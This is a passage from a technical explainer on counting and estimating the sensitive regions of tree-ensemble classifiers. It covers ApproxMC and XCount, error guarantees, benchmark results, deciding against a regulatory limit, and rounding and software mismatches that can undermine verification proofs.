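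The paper's own example has the same discrepancy. It has a gap of 80 and two regions, with scores of −15 and 70. The text correctly gives the count as 2, but the pseudocode would return 1. The pseudocode also omits the ordering constraints that the text requires. Without them, the result for our two-tree example would be 8, because impossible combinations of bits would count too. The line that limits the distance refers to only one feature, so with several sensitive features the others could change by any amount.

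These are most likely errors in the presentation, not in the experiments. Naik and colleagues measured the accuracy of their approximate counter against Ganak's counts, so a wrong ExactCount wouldn't affect those results. The paper appeared at the computer-aided verification conference CAV in 2026. *Code for "Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles"* (2026) is public, so anyone who wants to rely on the single-diagram method can first test it on a small example like this one.

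After the two corrections, the diagram of the sensitive regions is small. If y is 4 or more, the result is 0. If y is below 2, every valid band of x gives 1. If y is from 2 to below 4, only x of 3 or more gives 1. We can count its solutions in one pass from the bottom up, by giving each node the average of its two branches:

| Node | Share of assignments that give 1 |
|---|---|
| x < 5, reached if y < 2 and x < 3 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2 |
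| x < 3, reached if y < 2 | (1/2 + 1) / 2 = 3/4 |
| x < 3, reached if y is from 2 to below 4 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2 |
| y < 2, reached if y < 4 | (3/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 5/8 |
| y < 4, the root | (5/8 + 0) / 2 = 5/16 |

Four bits have 16 assignments, so there are 16 × 5/16 = 5 sensitive regions.

The same pass can compute the volume if we replace the equal halves with probabilities. With x and y uniform between 0 and 10, x is below 3 with probability 0.3, and y is below 2 with probability 0.5 given that it is below 4. The two nodes that test x < 3 then have the values 1 and 0.7, the node that tests y < 2 has 0.85, and the root has 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. So we can compute several of the four quantities from a single diagram, provided that it fits in memory.

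### Earlier quantitative verification

The fairness score that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025 is already a quantitative measure of fairness in tree ensembles, so Naik and colleagues' statement that they know of no earlier work on quantitative sensitivity or fairness in these models is too broad. Their new contribution is to count the sensitive regions under the gap definition, with a guarantee on the error of the count. Decision diagrams for forests aren't new either, since other researchers had merged the trees of a random forest into a single diagram to make its predictions easier to explain.

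For neural networks, the tool FairQuant computes the percentage of inputs it can certify as fair and the percentage it can show to be unfair. It refines its answer step by step and stops after a set number of rounds, so some inputs may remain undecided. Neural networks have no small list of thresholds that divides the input space into regions with constant scores, so an exact count is much harder.

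Researchers have also used model counting to check explanations. The ANCHOR method explains a prediction with a short rule and estimates how reliable the rule is, but it relies on heuristics. Narodytska et al. propose a way to assess such explanations, which amounts to counting how many of the inputs that satisfy the rule get the predicted class.

Counting can also measure group fairness, which compares the share of positive decisions in different groups and so needs only one count per group. If the groups in the two-tree example are the inputs with x below 3 and all others, the model accepts two of the three regions in one group and none of the six in the other. Naik and colleagues note that counting methods for group fairness don't carry over to sensitivity. For group fairness, each input can be checked on its own, whereas counting sensitive regions requires searching for a partner for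 each region and counting the region only once, however many partners it has.

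## Estimating the count within a guaranteed error

Exact counting doesn't scale well. In the benchmark by Naik and colleagues, Ganak finished fewer than a quarter of the instances and the single-diagram method about one in twenty. But a bank that has to show that at most 1% of a model's regions are sensitive can use an estimate instead of an exact count, provided that the estimate's error has a proven bound.

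### The (ε, δ) guarantee

An (ε, δ) guarantee sets a relative error ε and a probability δ that the error turns out larger. For a true count C and an estimate Ĉ, it requires

Pr[(1 − ε)C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε)C] ≥ 1 − δ.

Naik and colleagues use ε = δ = 0.1. If the true count is 1 million, the estimate lies between 900,000 and 1.1 million in at least 90% of runs. The 90% refers to the algorithm's random choices, so a second run on the same model can give a different estimate. Some counters use a slightly different range. For a true count C, *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) defines it as C/(1 + ε) to (1 + ε)C, which raises the lower end in this example to about 909,000.

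With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is 0 exactly when the model is not sensitive. If C = 0, both ends of the range are 0, so only an estimate of 0 is correct. If C is at least 1, the lower end is above 0, so an estimate of 0 is wrong.

Allowing a relative error doesn't avoid NP-hardness. An algorithm that met the guarantee in polynomial time for every ensemble would also be a fast randomised test for sensitivity, and repeating it a few times would make its errors negligible. Since deciding sensitivity is NP-complete, most researchers think no such algorithm exists. Estimating is still easier than exact counting, because a program that can call a SAT solver needs only a polynomial number of calls for an estimate, while nobody knows a comparable method for the exact count.

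### Sampling regions at random

The simplest estimator draws a random band for every feature and checks whether the resulting region is sensitive. With one sensitive feature and d = 1, a region has at most two possible partners, so each check takes at most three runs of the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, n samples give the share of sensitive regions to within ±t with probability at least 1 − δ if

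n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Estimating the count to within ±1 percentage point at 90% confidence requires about 15,000 samples. This number doesn't depend on the number of trees, their depth or the number of regions, so the method works just as well on a model with 10^55 regions.

Random sampling can be this fast because its error is absolute. If the true share is 0.5%, an estimate of 0 is within one percentage point and counts as correct, so the sampler never has to distinguish a few sensitive regions from none. A relative error requires far more samples when the share q is small. A standard bound gives

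n ≥ 3 ln(2/δ) / (ε²q).

| True share of sensitive regions | Samples for 10% relative error at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 |
| 1% | 90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 million |
| 1 in a million | 900 million |

A team could run 90,000 samples in seconds or minutes, but 900 million would take a lot of computing, and sensitive regions can be much rarer than one in a million. Sampling also can't prove that a model has no sensitive regions. If 15,000 samples contain none, we can conclude with 90% confidence that the share is below about 0.015%. A model with 10^55 regions could still have more than 10^51 sensitive ones.

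### Random hashing with ApproxMC

ApproxMC, introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), estimates how many assignments satisfy a formula without relying on random sampling to find rare ones. It repeatedly cuts the set of solutions roughly in half until what remains is small enough to list.

Each cut is a random parity constraint. The program picks about half of the variables at random, then randomly chooses whether an even or odd number of them must be true. Once few enough solutions remain, a SAT solver lists them, and the program doubles their number once for each constraint it has added.

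Suppose one parity constraint covers the bits x < 3 and y < 2 in the two-tree example, which has five sensitive regions for G = 3.5 and d = 1. Three of the regions have an even number of these bits equal to 1 and two have an odd number, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6 or 2 × 2 = 4, depending on which parity the constraint requires. In practice, ApproxMC would return exactly 5, because it adds constraints only when there are too many solutions to list.

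The cost depends heavily on ε. According to the pseudocode in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020), the program stops cutting once the number of remaining solutions is below

1 + 9.84 (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) (1 + 1/ε)²,

if it uses ordinary hash functions. This limit is about 73 for ε = 0.8 and 1,300 for ε = 0.1. A single run can be unlucky, so the program repeats the procedure 17 log₂(3/δ) times, rounded up, and returns the median. For δ = 0.1 that is 84 runs, compared with 172 in the 2013 version. At ε = δ = 0.1, the solver may therefore have to find about 109,000 solutions, in addition to the search for the right number of constraints.

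A small δ also requires more computation. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) reduces this computation by rounding the intermediate counts. The resulting counter solved 204 more of 1,890 instances than ApproxMC and was about four times as fast. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) still calls ApproxMC the state of the art in approximate counting.

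ApproxMC supports projection, so it can count regions instead of pairs. But for a tree ensemble it needs the CNF formula described earlier, which it must solve repeatedly with extra parity constraints.

### XCount's subproblems

XCount, the tool by Naik and colleagues, uses decision diagrams instead of the CNF formula. A single diagram for the whole ensemble usually becomes too large, so XCount builds many small ones.

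We call a choice of one band for each sensitive feature a setting. XCount lists all settings and forms a subproblem from every two that differ in at most d threshold bits. It then handles each subproblem as follows:

1. Fix the sensitive features to the first setting and remove all tree branches that can no longer be reached. Do the same for the second setting. Neither set of pruned trees tests a sensitive feature any more.
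2. For each tree, subtract the second pruned version from the first and store the difference as an ADD.
3. Add up the differences of all trees. The result shows how much the raw score changes between the two settings, for any values of the non-sensitive features.
4. Replace every leaf greater than G by 1 and every other leaf by 0. The solutions of this binary diagram are the bands of the non-sensitive features for which the change exceeds the gap.

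In the two-tree example with G = 3.5 and d = 1, the settings are the bands A, B and C of x, and there are two pairs of neighbours:

| Pair | Difference in Tree 1 | Difference in Tree 2 | Solutions | Sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 if y is below 2, otherwise 3 | 0 | y below 2 | 2 |
| B, C | 0 | 4 if y is below 4, otherwise 0 | y below 2, y from 2 to below 4 | 4 |

Each solution gives two sensitive regions, one per band in the pair, so the first subproblem has two regions and the second has four. The region in band B with y below 2 appears in both subproblems, so the total is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

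XCount considers only positive differences, so it must run every pair in both orders. The reverse orders add nothing in this example because the score never rises as x increases.

### Why the difference diagrams stay small

When two settings differ in a single threshold bit, every tree that doesn't test that threshold has a difference of 0. Tree 2 drops out of the first subproblem because it never compares x with 3, and Tree 1 drops out of the second because it never compares x with 5.

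This helps a great deal in larger models. A hundred trees of depth 6 contain at most 6,300 tests, and the largest Higgs model in the benchmark has 2,559 thresholds, so each threshold occurs in at most about 2.5 tests on average. A typical subproblem at d = 1 therefore involves only two or three trees, but some involve many more. A yes-or-no feature has only one useful threshold, so if 40 trees test that feature, its one subproblem involves all 40.

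XCount has to solve many more subproblems when there are several sensitive features or d is larger. One feature with 20 thresholds has 20 pairs of settings at d = 1, and 210 if d is unlimited. Three such features have 26,460 pairs at d = 1 (twice as many if XCount runs both orders). XCount can process the pairs in parallel, but it is best suited to questions about one or two features.

XCount counts the solutions of every subproblem exactly and approximates only in the last step, when it merges the overlapping results. The problem remains hard because a subproblem's diagram can grow exponentially.

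### Estimating the size of an overlapping union

XCount merges the results with a method from database research, presented by Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty (2026) in *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model*. The method estimates how many different elements a series of overlapping sets contains. It requires a program that can compute the size of each set, draw a random element from it, and test whether a given element belongs to it. All three operations are fast for a binary decision diagram. To draw a solution, for instance, a program computes for every node the share of assignments that lead to 1, as in the previous section, then walks down from the root, choosing each branch with probability proportional to its share.

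The method keeps a small store of sampled regions and a sampling probability p, which is 1 at the start. For each subproblem, XCount does the following:

1. Remove from the store every region that belongs to the current subproblem.
2. Draw a random number N from a Poisson distribution whose mean is p times the number of regions in the subproblem.
3. If the store and the N new regions together would reach a fixed limit, halve p. To match the new p, discard each stored region with probability 1/2 and reduce N by a coin flip for each of the N planned samples. Repeat until everything fits.
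4. Draw N random regions from the subproblem and add them to the store.

At the end, the estimate is the size of the store divided by p.

Step 1 prevents double counting. Suppose the limit is 6,577 and two subproblems have 1 million regions each and share half of them, so the true total is 1.5 million. After the first subproblem, p is 1/256 and the store holds about 3,906 regions. When the second subproblem arrives, XCount removes the stored regions that also belong to it, about 1,953, and then adds about 3,906 of its regions. The store now holds about 5,859 regions, which gives an estimate of 5,859 × 256, or about 1.5 million. Without the removal, the shared regions would have two chances to enter the store and the estimate would be about 2 million.

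The limit on the store is

max( 12 ln(24/δ) / ε², 6 (ln(6/δ) + ln m) ),

where m is the number of subproblems. For ε = δ = 0.1 the first term is about 6,600, and the second term could exceed it only if m had hundreds of digits. The limit doesn't depend on the count, so 6,600 samples are enough whether there are a million sensitive regions or 10^50. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to about 26,300, while reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it only to about 9,300.

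XCount's version of the method comes from pepin, which counts the solutions of formulas that join "and" terms with "or". In *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter*, Soos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) found the original algorithm impractical, partly because drawing from a binomial distribution over about 2^100 elements took too long. They used a Poisson distribution instead and postponed choosing a sample's values until the program needed them. On 900 test formulas, pepin was about 40 times as fast as earlier counters, measured by an average running time that penalises time-outs.

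### Why the estimate is accurate

Let C be the true count and T the limit on the store's size. If p has fallen to 2^(−j) by the end, the size of the store follows a Poisson distribution with mean C/2^j. The proof considers two ways the estimate can be wrong.

The first is that p ends at a suitable level, where the mean size of the store is at least T/4, but the store happens to be unusually full or empty. For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the probability of a relative error above ε is at most 2 exp(−ε²λ/3). At λ = T/4, the formula for T makes this bound δ/12.

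The second is that XCount halves p too often, leaving too few samples for an accurate estimate. This can happen only if the store reaches its limit at a level where its mean size is below T/2. The probability of this is at most exp(−T/6) for each subproblem and at most δ/6 across all of them.

Because p depends on the random draws, the proof has to add up the first kind of error over all suitable levels. Naik and colleagues multiply the bound for one level by the number of levels and state that the result is at most δ/6. Since each level contributes δ/12, this is true only if there are no more than two levels. If C is 10^12 and δ is 0.1, there are 30 suitable levels and the printed expression equals 0.25, which is more than the error the theorem allows.

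A geometric argument can repair the theorem. The mean size of the store doubles with each step back to an earlier level, so the bound shrinks extremely fast. For δ = 0.1, the last suitable level contributes 0.0083, the one before it 0.000035, and the others almost nothing. The total is below δ/6 however many levels there are. XCount's proof is based on the one by Soos and colleagues, which includes this step.

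The two kinds of error add up to at most δ/3, so the guarantee is conservative. When the count is large, the final store usually holds between 3,300 and 6,600 regions, so the error is typically 1% to 2%.

### Two problems in the printed algorithm

XCount's pseudocode produces an estimate that is half the true count on average. The mean in step 2 is p times the number of solutions of the subproblem's diagram, although each solution stands for two regions. The pseudocode then combines each sampled solution with one of the two settings, chosen at random, so each region enters the store at half the intended rate. For the two-tree example, the average estimate is 2.5 instead of 5.

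The mistake is probably only in the pseudocode, because a solution corresponds to two regions in the worked example in the paper's appendix. A program with this mistake would also have shown errors of about 50% when Naik and colleagues compared it with Ganak, and they report no errors of that size. To correct the pseudocode, we double the number of solutions before drawing N. Without this change, a reimplementation would give an estimate of about 0.8% for a model with 1.6% of its regions sensitive, so its user could approve a model that violates a limit.

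The other problem is that XCount's estimates are unreliable for small counts, because it draws a Poisson number of samples even when p is 1 and it could keep every region. With the factor of two corrected, the estimate for the two-tree example is a Poisson variable with mean 5. It equals 5 in only 18% of runs, and since 4 and 6 are both off by 20%, the guarantee fails in the other 82%. A model with two sensitive regions would get an estimate of 0 with probability 13.5%, which is more than δ = 0.1.

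The proof assumes that at least one level is suitable. For ε = δ = 0.1, this requires a count of at least about 1,644, so the proof does not cover smaller counts. In practice, the guarantee holds from roughly 270 regions upwards, because a Poisson variable with that mean stays within 10% of it about 90% of the time.

The original algorithm by Meel and colleagues doesn't have this weakness. It draws distinct elements, and their number follows a binomial distribution, so at p = 1 it keeps all of them and a small count is exact. Meel and colleagues have also formalised their theorems and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Returning to the binomial distribution would probably add little time, since pepin averaged 2.28 seconds with it on the 900 test formulas and 2.16 seconds with the Poisson distribution. It would be even simpler to list all sensitive regions when there are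 only a few thousand.

### The benchmark

Naik and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6 on ten data sets. For each ensemble, they usually picked eight features at random and tested each one separately, which gave 3,194 instances. Every run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. They set d = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, and used G = 2 for most data sets. All methods used leaf values rounded to three decimal places.

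| Method | Instances finished | Share | Average time, with a failure counted as 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 | 49% | 1,937 s |
| Ganak | 721 | 23% | 2,901 s |
| ApproxMC | 579 | 18% | 3,005 s |
| Single diagram | 153 | 5% | 3,428 s |

Naik and colleagues describe XCount's advantage as an order of magnitude, but it finished 2.2 times as many instances as Ganak. We can work out from the penalised averages that successful runs took about 3 minutes for XCount, 8 minutes for Ganak, 5 minutes for ApproxMC and only 19 seconds for the single diagram. The single diagram tends to finish quickly or not at all, so it is worth trying first on a small model.

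Ganak finished more instances than ApproxMC even though it is a nearly exact counter, probably largely because ε = 0.1 is a strict setting. Soos and colleagues compared approximate counters at ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.36, where ApproxMC would have to list far fewer solutions. XCount also needs more samples when ε is smaller, but drawing a sample from a finished diagram takes much less computation than finding a solution with a SAT solver.

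XCount's success depends strongly on the number of thresholds. It finished fewer than half of the instances with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest model for each data set had 712 to 4,597. These models are much smaller than the largest ones for which SViM can decide sensitivity, which have 800 trees. A smaller gap G also slowed XCount. More memory might extend its range, since the 4 GB limit was low for a server with 629 GB.

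XCount's estimates were within 10% of the exact count on 99% of the instances that Ganak also finished. There were at most 721 such instances, probably the easier ones, and they make up less than half of those XCount finished. An error above 10% should almost never occur when the count is large, so the remaining 1% may come from models with few sensitive regions.

### Where the gain comes from

Naik and colleagues ran several variants of XCount on models trained on the Adult census data set to find out which part of it matters most. They tested every feature that occurred in 40 models, 509 instances in total.

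| Variant | Instances finished |
|---|---|
| Subproblems written as CNF and passed to Ganak, without merging | 33 |
| Single diagram | 68 |
| Subproblems, with all trees added before subtracting | 197 |
| Subproblems, with exact merging | 289 |
| XCount | 345 |

XCount finished 277 more instances than the single diagram, and the variant with exact merging achieved 221 of these. Splitting the problem and subtracting tree by tree therefore account for about 80% of the gain, and sampling for the other 20%. If XCount instead adds up all trees for each setting before subtracting, it has to build two large diagrams before anything cancels, and it finishes only 197 instances.

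The variant with CNF formulas did worst even though it never merged results, so small subproblems alone are not enough. Writing sums of leaf values as clauses seems to be the main obstacle for both Ganak and ApproxMC.

Exact merging deserves more attention than it gets in this experiment. All the instances have one sensitive feature and d = 1, so a region belongs to at most two pairs of neighbouring bands, one for each threshold at the edge of its band. We can get the total by adding the counts for all pairs and subtracting the regions that neighbouring pairs share, as we did above with 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. A program finds the shared regions by combining two diagrams with "and", which is slow only if both are large. With more sensitive features or a larger d, a region can belong to many pairs, and sampling becomes more useful.

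A team with a question about one feature should try exact merging before XCount's estimate. Exact merging finished 84% as many instances as the estimate did, and its result has no sampling error to explain to a regulator.

### Deciding whether a model meets a limit

Suppose that the regulator in the previous section, who allows sensitivity on at most 1% of the input space, means 1% of the regions. To apply this limit, we have to turn the guarantee around. If the estimate is within a factor 1 ± ε of the true share, the true share lies between

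estimate / (1 + ε) and estimate / (1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1, the whole range is at or below 1% if the estimate is at most 0.9%, and above 1% if the estimate is above 1.1%. If the estimate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, the result is undecided.

| Estimate | Range of the true share | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 0.77% to 0.94% | accept |
| 0.95% | 0.86% to 1.06% | undecided |
| 1.05% | 0.95% to 1.17% | undecided |
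| 1.15% | 1.05% to 1.28% | reject |

It would be wrong to add 10% to the estimate and compare the result with the limit. An estimate of 0.905% would pass this test, but the true share could be 1.006%. (With ApproxMC's range, C/(1 + ε) to (1 + ε)C, adding 10% is correct and the limit for acceptance is 0.909%.)

For an undecided model, the team can repeat the estimate with a smaller ε. At ε = 0.02, only estimates above 0.98% and up to 1.02% remain undecided, but XCount's store needs about 164,000 regions instead of 6,600. If the true share is very close to 1%, the model will stay undecided at any practical ε, and the team needs an exact count or a better model.

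δ matters as much as ε. At δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows one decision in ten to be wrong, which is too many for an approval procedure, although XCount's actual error rate should be much lower when the count is large. A bank that checks 13 features at δ = 0.1 each has no useful guarantee that all 13 results are right. Setting δ to 0.1/13 for each feature gives a joint guarantee of 90% and raises the limit on the store only to about 9,700. The procedure should also fix the number of runs in advance, because a developer could otherwise rerun the estimate until an error lets the model pass.

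Similar checks exist for neural networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool that estimates how many inputs of a binarized network satisfy a property, with a controllable error. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) addresses the regulator's question directly by testing whether a property holds for a specified share of the inputs.

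Random sampling can check a 1% limit without XCount. By the earlier formula, 90,000 randomly drawn regions estimate a share of 1% with a relative error of 10% at 90% confidence, so the same limits of 0.9% and 1.1% apply. With one sensitive feature and d = 1, this takes at most 270,000 runs of the model, and it works for ensembles far beyond XCount's range. The published experiments don't include this comparison. XCount is more useful when the permitted share is far smaller, such as one in a million, or when a developer wants to compare two models whose sensitive regions are so rare that random sampling would find too few to tell the models apart.

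## Checking the verifier: rounding, software behaviour and proofs

A model can pass verification against a 1% limit on sensitive regions and still exceed that limit in use. The solver checks a formula derived from the trained model, and if the formula doesn't match the software that makes the predictions, a correct proof doesn't guarantee anything about those predictions. Most mismatches come from details that the mathematical definition of a tree leaves out.

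### Thresholds and 32-bit numbers

XGBoost sends an input to a node's "yes" branch if the feature is below the threshold, while scikit-learn does so if the feature is at most the threshold. A translation that uses the wrong rule gives wrong scores for inputs exactly on a threshold. In the two-tree example, the input x = 3, y = 1 scores −1 under XGBoost's rule and 5 under scikit-learn's.

Publications can mix the rules too. Naik and colleagues define a tree's tests with "at most" but its threshold bits with "below". This doesn't change their counts, because the regions keep their scores and only the points on their edges change region. But the mismatch can invalidate a counterexample or a certificate when a feature takes whole numbers, such as age.

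XGBoost and scikit-learn's forests also convert inputs to 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. An account balance of 16,777,217 pence becomes 16,777,216, so it passes a test for "at most 16,777,216" although it is too high. A proof that a model is not sensitive still holds after this conversion if the verifier uses the thresholds exactly as the library stores them, because the converted numbers are also inputs and equal values stay equal. A robustness certificate may not hold, because the conversion can push an input slightly beyond the certified distance. A team can allow for this by subtracting the largest possible conversion error from that distance.

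Adding the leaf values causes further rounding, and the result depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and three trees output 4.00, −0.004 and −4.00. Adding the first two gives 3.996, which rounds to 4.00, so the total is 0 and the class is positive. If the computer adds 4.00 and −4.00 first, the total is −0.004 and the class is negative. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the order of summation and multi-threading as reasons for slightly different results between runs.

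With 32-bit numbers, this error is small. For 100 trees whose partial sums stay between −16 and 16, the total is off by at most 99 × 2^(−21), or about 0.00005. A verifier can allow for this by lowering the required score by that amount when it searches for violations.

### Missing values and categories

Real records often have missing values. XGBoost learns during training which branch a missing value should take at each node, and recent versions of scikit-learn's trees and forests do something similar. Ahmad and colleagues divide the number line into bands, with no band for missing values.

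This omission can make a proof false for the deployed model. Suppose that Tree 1 sends a missing x to its "yes" branch and Tree 2 sends it to its "no" branch. For y below 2, the trees then output +4 and −3, for a score of 1. We proved earlier that no input has a score strictly between −1 and 2, but that proof holds only when x is a number. To cover missing values, the formula needs an extra bit per feature to record whether the value is missing, which raises the number of regions in the example from 9 to 16.

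Zeros can cause the same problem. A sparse table omits zeros to save memory, and XGBoost's trees treat the omitted entries as missing. An ordinary table keeps the zeros, so the same record can take different branches and get a different score.

Categorical features need their own encoding if the library splits on sets of categories. XGBoost can send categories 0 and 3 one way and categories 1, 2 and 4 the other, which no single threshold can describe. The formula then needs one bit per category, with exactly one bit set to 1. Scikit-learn's forests treat category codes as ordinary numbers, so threshold bits work for them.

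### The base score

XGBoost adds a constant, determined by the base score, to the sum of the leaf values. For binary classification, it reports the base score as a probability but adds the corresponding log-odds. A base score of 0.5 adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, but a base score of 0.9 adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A translator could easily leave out the constant or add 0.9 instead of 2.2.

A verifier that ignores the base score can miss violations. Without a base score, changing x in the two-tree example cannot change the class when y is 4 or more, because the scores are −1, −4 and −4. With a base score of 0.9, they become 1.2, −1.8 and −1.8, so moving x from band A to band B flips the class, even at p = 0.15. The verifier would wrongly report that no such pair exists.

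A tree without splits can add a similar constant because, according to XGBoost, it may still have a single leaf with a non-zero score. A translator that skips such trees as empty shifts every score. Neither mistake affects the gap definition of sensitivity, because subtracting one score from another cancels the constant.

### Impossible inputs

Even a perfect copy of the trees can include inputs that never occur. Suppose x in the two-tree example is the number of late payments in the last four months. Then x is at most 4, so band C (x of 5 or more) is empty. For G = 3.5 and d = 1, two of the remaining six regions (33%) are sensitive, compared with five of nine (56%) if we include band C.

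A proof that a model is not sensitive remains valid even if the verifier includes impossible inputs. However, these inputs can cause false alarms and make a share too high or too low. Constraints that follow from the meaning of the data, such as "a total equals the sum of its parts", are safe to add to the formula, but those that only describe the training records weaken the proof.

### Comparing the formula with the software

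The most direct check is to compare the library's raw score for an input with the formula's. To get the formula's score, we fix the threshold bits to those of the input and let the solver determine the leaves. If the solver finds no solution for a valid input, the formula is contradictory, and the solver could then prove any property, even a false one.

For every threshold, this comparison should test the threshold itself and the nearest 32-bit number on each side, because ordinary test records rarely lie exactly on a threshold. A model with 2,559 thresholds needs 7,677 such inputs, which the library can process easily. The test should also cover missing values, every category, and both sparse and ordinary tables.

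The team should repeat the comparison after every software update. Capital One's blog post *Pitfalls of Incorrectly Tuned XGBoost Hyperparameters* reports that the same model object predicted 0.05176 under XGBoost 1.2.0 and 0.05133 under version 1.3.0, a difference of 0.82%, which was much greater than expected. A proof should therefore state which version of the library it applies to.

### SensPB's rounding

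Some verifiers change the model because they need short or whole numbers. SensPB scales the leaf values by α, then rounds them and the required scores to integers, always in the direction that makes violations easier to find. A result of "not sensitive" therefore holds for the original model too.

The price is that a reported pair may fall short of the target. With m trees, rounding changes the sum of the scaled leaf values by less than m and the required sum by less than 1. Ahmad and colleagues therefore guarantee a score of only

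δ − (m + 1)/α

for the positive input, and the negative of this for the other. For 100 trees, α = 1,000 and p = 0.15, the required score is 0.619, but the guarantee is only 0.619 − 0.101 = 0.518. This corresponds to a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.65.

In the published experiments, α was ten times the number of trees, so the shortfall is about 0.1 for ensembles of any size. The shortfall matters more when p is small. For p = 0.02, the required score is 0.08, which is less than the possible shortfall, so a reported pair may not change class.

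Running the original model on the two inputs shows whether the pair is genuine. If it isn't, another pair might still meet the target, so the team can raise α and run the solver again. With α = 10,000, the guaranteed score in the example rises to 0.609, which corresponds to a probability of 0.648. Ahmad and colleagues prove that every model has some α large enough to exclude all false pairs, but larger numbers may slow the solver.

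### XCount's rounding

XCount, which estimates the number of sensitive regions, kept three decimal places of every leaf value in the published experiments. This can change the difference between two leaves of one tree by up to 0.001. Over 100 trees, the difference between two raw scores can therefore be off by up to 0.1. For the Higgs and Supersymmetry data sets, Naik and colleagues used a gap of 0.05, which is half of this maximum error.

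The actual error is usually much smaller, because the rounding errors of trees that the sensitive feature does not affect cancel out. The error is at most 0.003 (6% of the gap of 0.05) if a change in the sensitive feature affects three trees, but can reach 0.04 (80%) if it affects 40.

A tiny rounding error can change a count considerably if many differences lie close to the gap. Suppose the +1 leaf of Tree 2 is really 1.0004, and we count sensitive regions for G = 4 and d = 1. When y is below 4, moving x from band B to band C changes the score by 4.0004. This exceeds the gap, so the model has five sensitive regions. After rounding, the change is exactly 4, which does not exceed the gap, and only two sensitive regions remain.

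The (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't cover the error from rounding leaf values, because its proof takes the set of regions in every subproblem as given and bounds only the error from sampling them. The comparison with Ganak's counts can't reveal the rounding error either, since both programs used the same rounded values.

A team can bound the effect of rounding by counting twice. If rounding changes a score difference by at most e, the true count lies between the counts for the gaps G + e and G − e. In the example, e is at most 0.002, and the two counts are 2 and 5. If the counts are far apart, the team can set XCount to keep more decimal places. This may make the diagrams larger.

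### Rounding in weighted counts

A weighted count that measures volume can become too small to store. In an image model with 784 pixels and six equally wide bands per pixel, each region takes up 6^(−784), or about 10^(−610), of the input space. Double precision cannot represent numbers this small, so the program stores 0, and a model with a few sensitive regions would appear to have none.

This happens in practice. Of the 628 calculations that failed in Bryant's test with random weights, 209 gave 0 and 419 gave infinity. Another 45 failed when Bryant used the weights that came with the 100 benchmark formulas. As described earlier, storing the exponent separately solves the problem.

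Ordinary rounding errors stay small as long as no weight is negative, because adding positive numbers cannot cancel their leading digits. Cancellation happens when two nearly equal numbers are subtracted. For example, if two models have sensitive volumes of 0.34000000 and 0.33999990, each correct to about eight digits, the difference is 0.0000001, and only about one of its digits is reliable. Teams comparing very similar models should therefore compute the volumes with extra precision.

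For formulas with both positive and negative weights, Bryant computes an interval guaranteed to contain the true value. If the interval is too wide even at high precision, the program switches to exact fractions. These fractions can become very large, and in one experiment the numbers in a single addition took up more than a gigabyte.

### Proof logs for yes-or-no answers

Errors in the solver are a separate risk. A user can easily check a sensitive pair by running the model on it, but can't check the answer "no pair exists" this way. A proof log lists the solver's inference steps so that a much smaller program can check them.

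A SAT solver's log lists the clauses it learned, each with the earlier clauses from which it follows. The checker assumes that the new clause is false and looks for a contradiction. Take the part of the two-tree example with y of 4 or more, where c and d are the bits for y < 2 and y < 4, and k₁ is the variable for Tree 1's +4 leaf. The formula contains these clauses:

(not d), (not c or d), (not k₁ or c).

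To check the new clause "not k₁", the checker sets k₁ to true. The last clause then makes c true and the second makes d true, which contradicts the first clause. If the log ends with a clause that nothing can satisfy, the formula has no solution.

Logs for pseudo-Boolean solvers record steps that derive inequalities. For example, adding a + b ≥ 1 and a + (1 − b) ≥ 1 gives 2a ≥ 1. Since a can only be 0 or 1, dividing by 2 and rounding up gives a ≥ 1. The best-known format for such logs is VeriPB. Its checker CakePB is itself formally verified, as Fichte and Szeider note in *count-catcher* (2026).

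Ahmad and colleagues don't describe a proof log for SensPB, nor do Naik and colleagues for XCount, and no tree verifier seems to give its users one yet. SensPB is probably the easiest to extend. Its constraints are already pseudo-Boolean, and a dedicated pseudo-Boolean solver performed about as well as Z3, so a solver that writes VeriPB logs could replace Z3. SViM would be harder to extend because it relies on Gurobi, which computes in floating point and accepts solutions that violate constraints by a tiny amount.

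### Certificates for exact counts

A count needs a stronger certificate than a yes-or-no answer, because the checker has to make sure that the counter missed no solution and counted none twice. In certified compilation, the counter turns the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes from which the count is easy to compute. The certificate format CPOG, introduced in 2023, contains the circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the formula. A checker has to establish three facts:

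1. Every solution of the formula makes the circuit true.
2. Every assignment that makes the circuit true is a solution of the formula.
3. The parts of every "and" share no variables, and the two parts of every "or" are never true together.

The third fact allows the checker to multiply at every "and" and add at every "or". For G = 3.5 and d = 1, the sensitive regions of the two-tree example form a circuit with two main parts:

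| Part of the circuit | Bands of y | Bands of x | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| y below 2, any x | 1 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| y from 2 to below 4, x of 3 or more | 1 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

No input belongs to both parts, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5.

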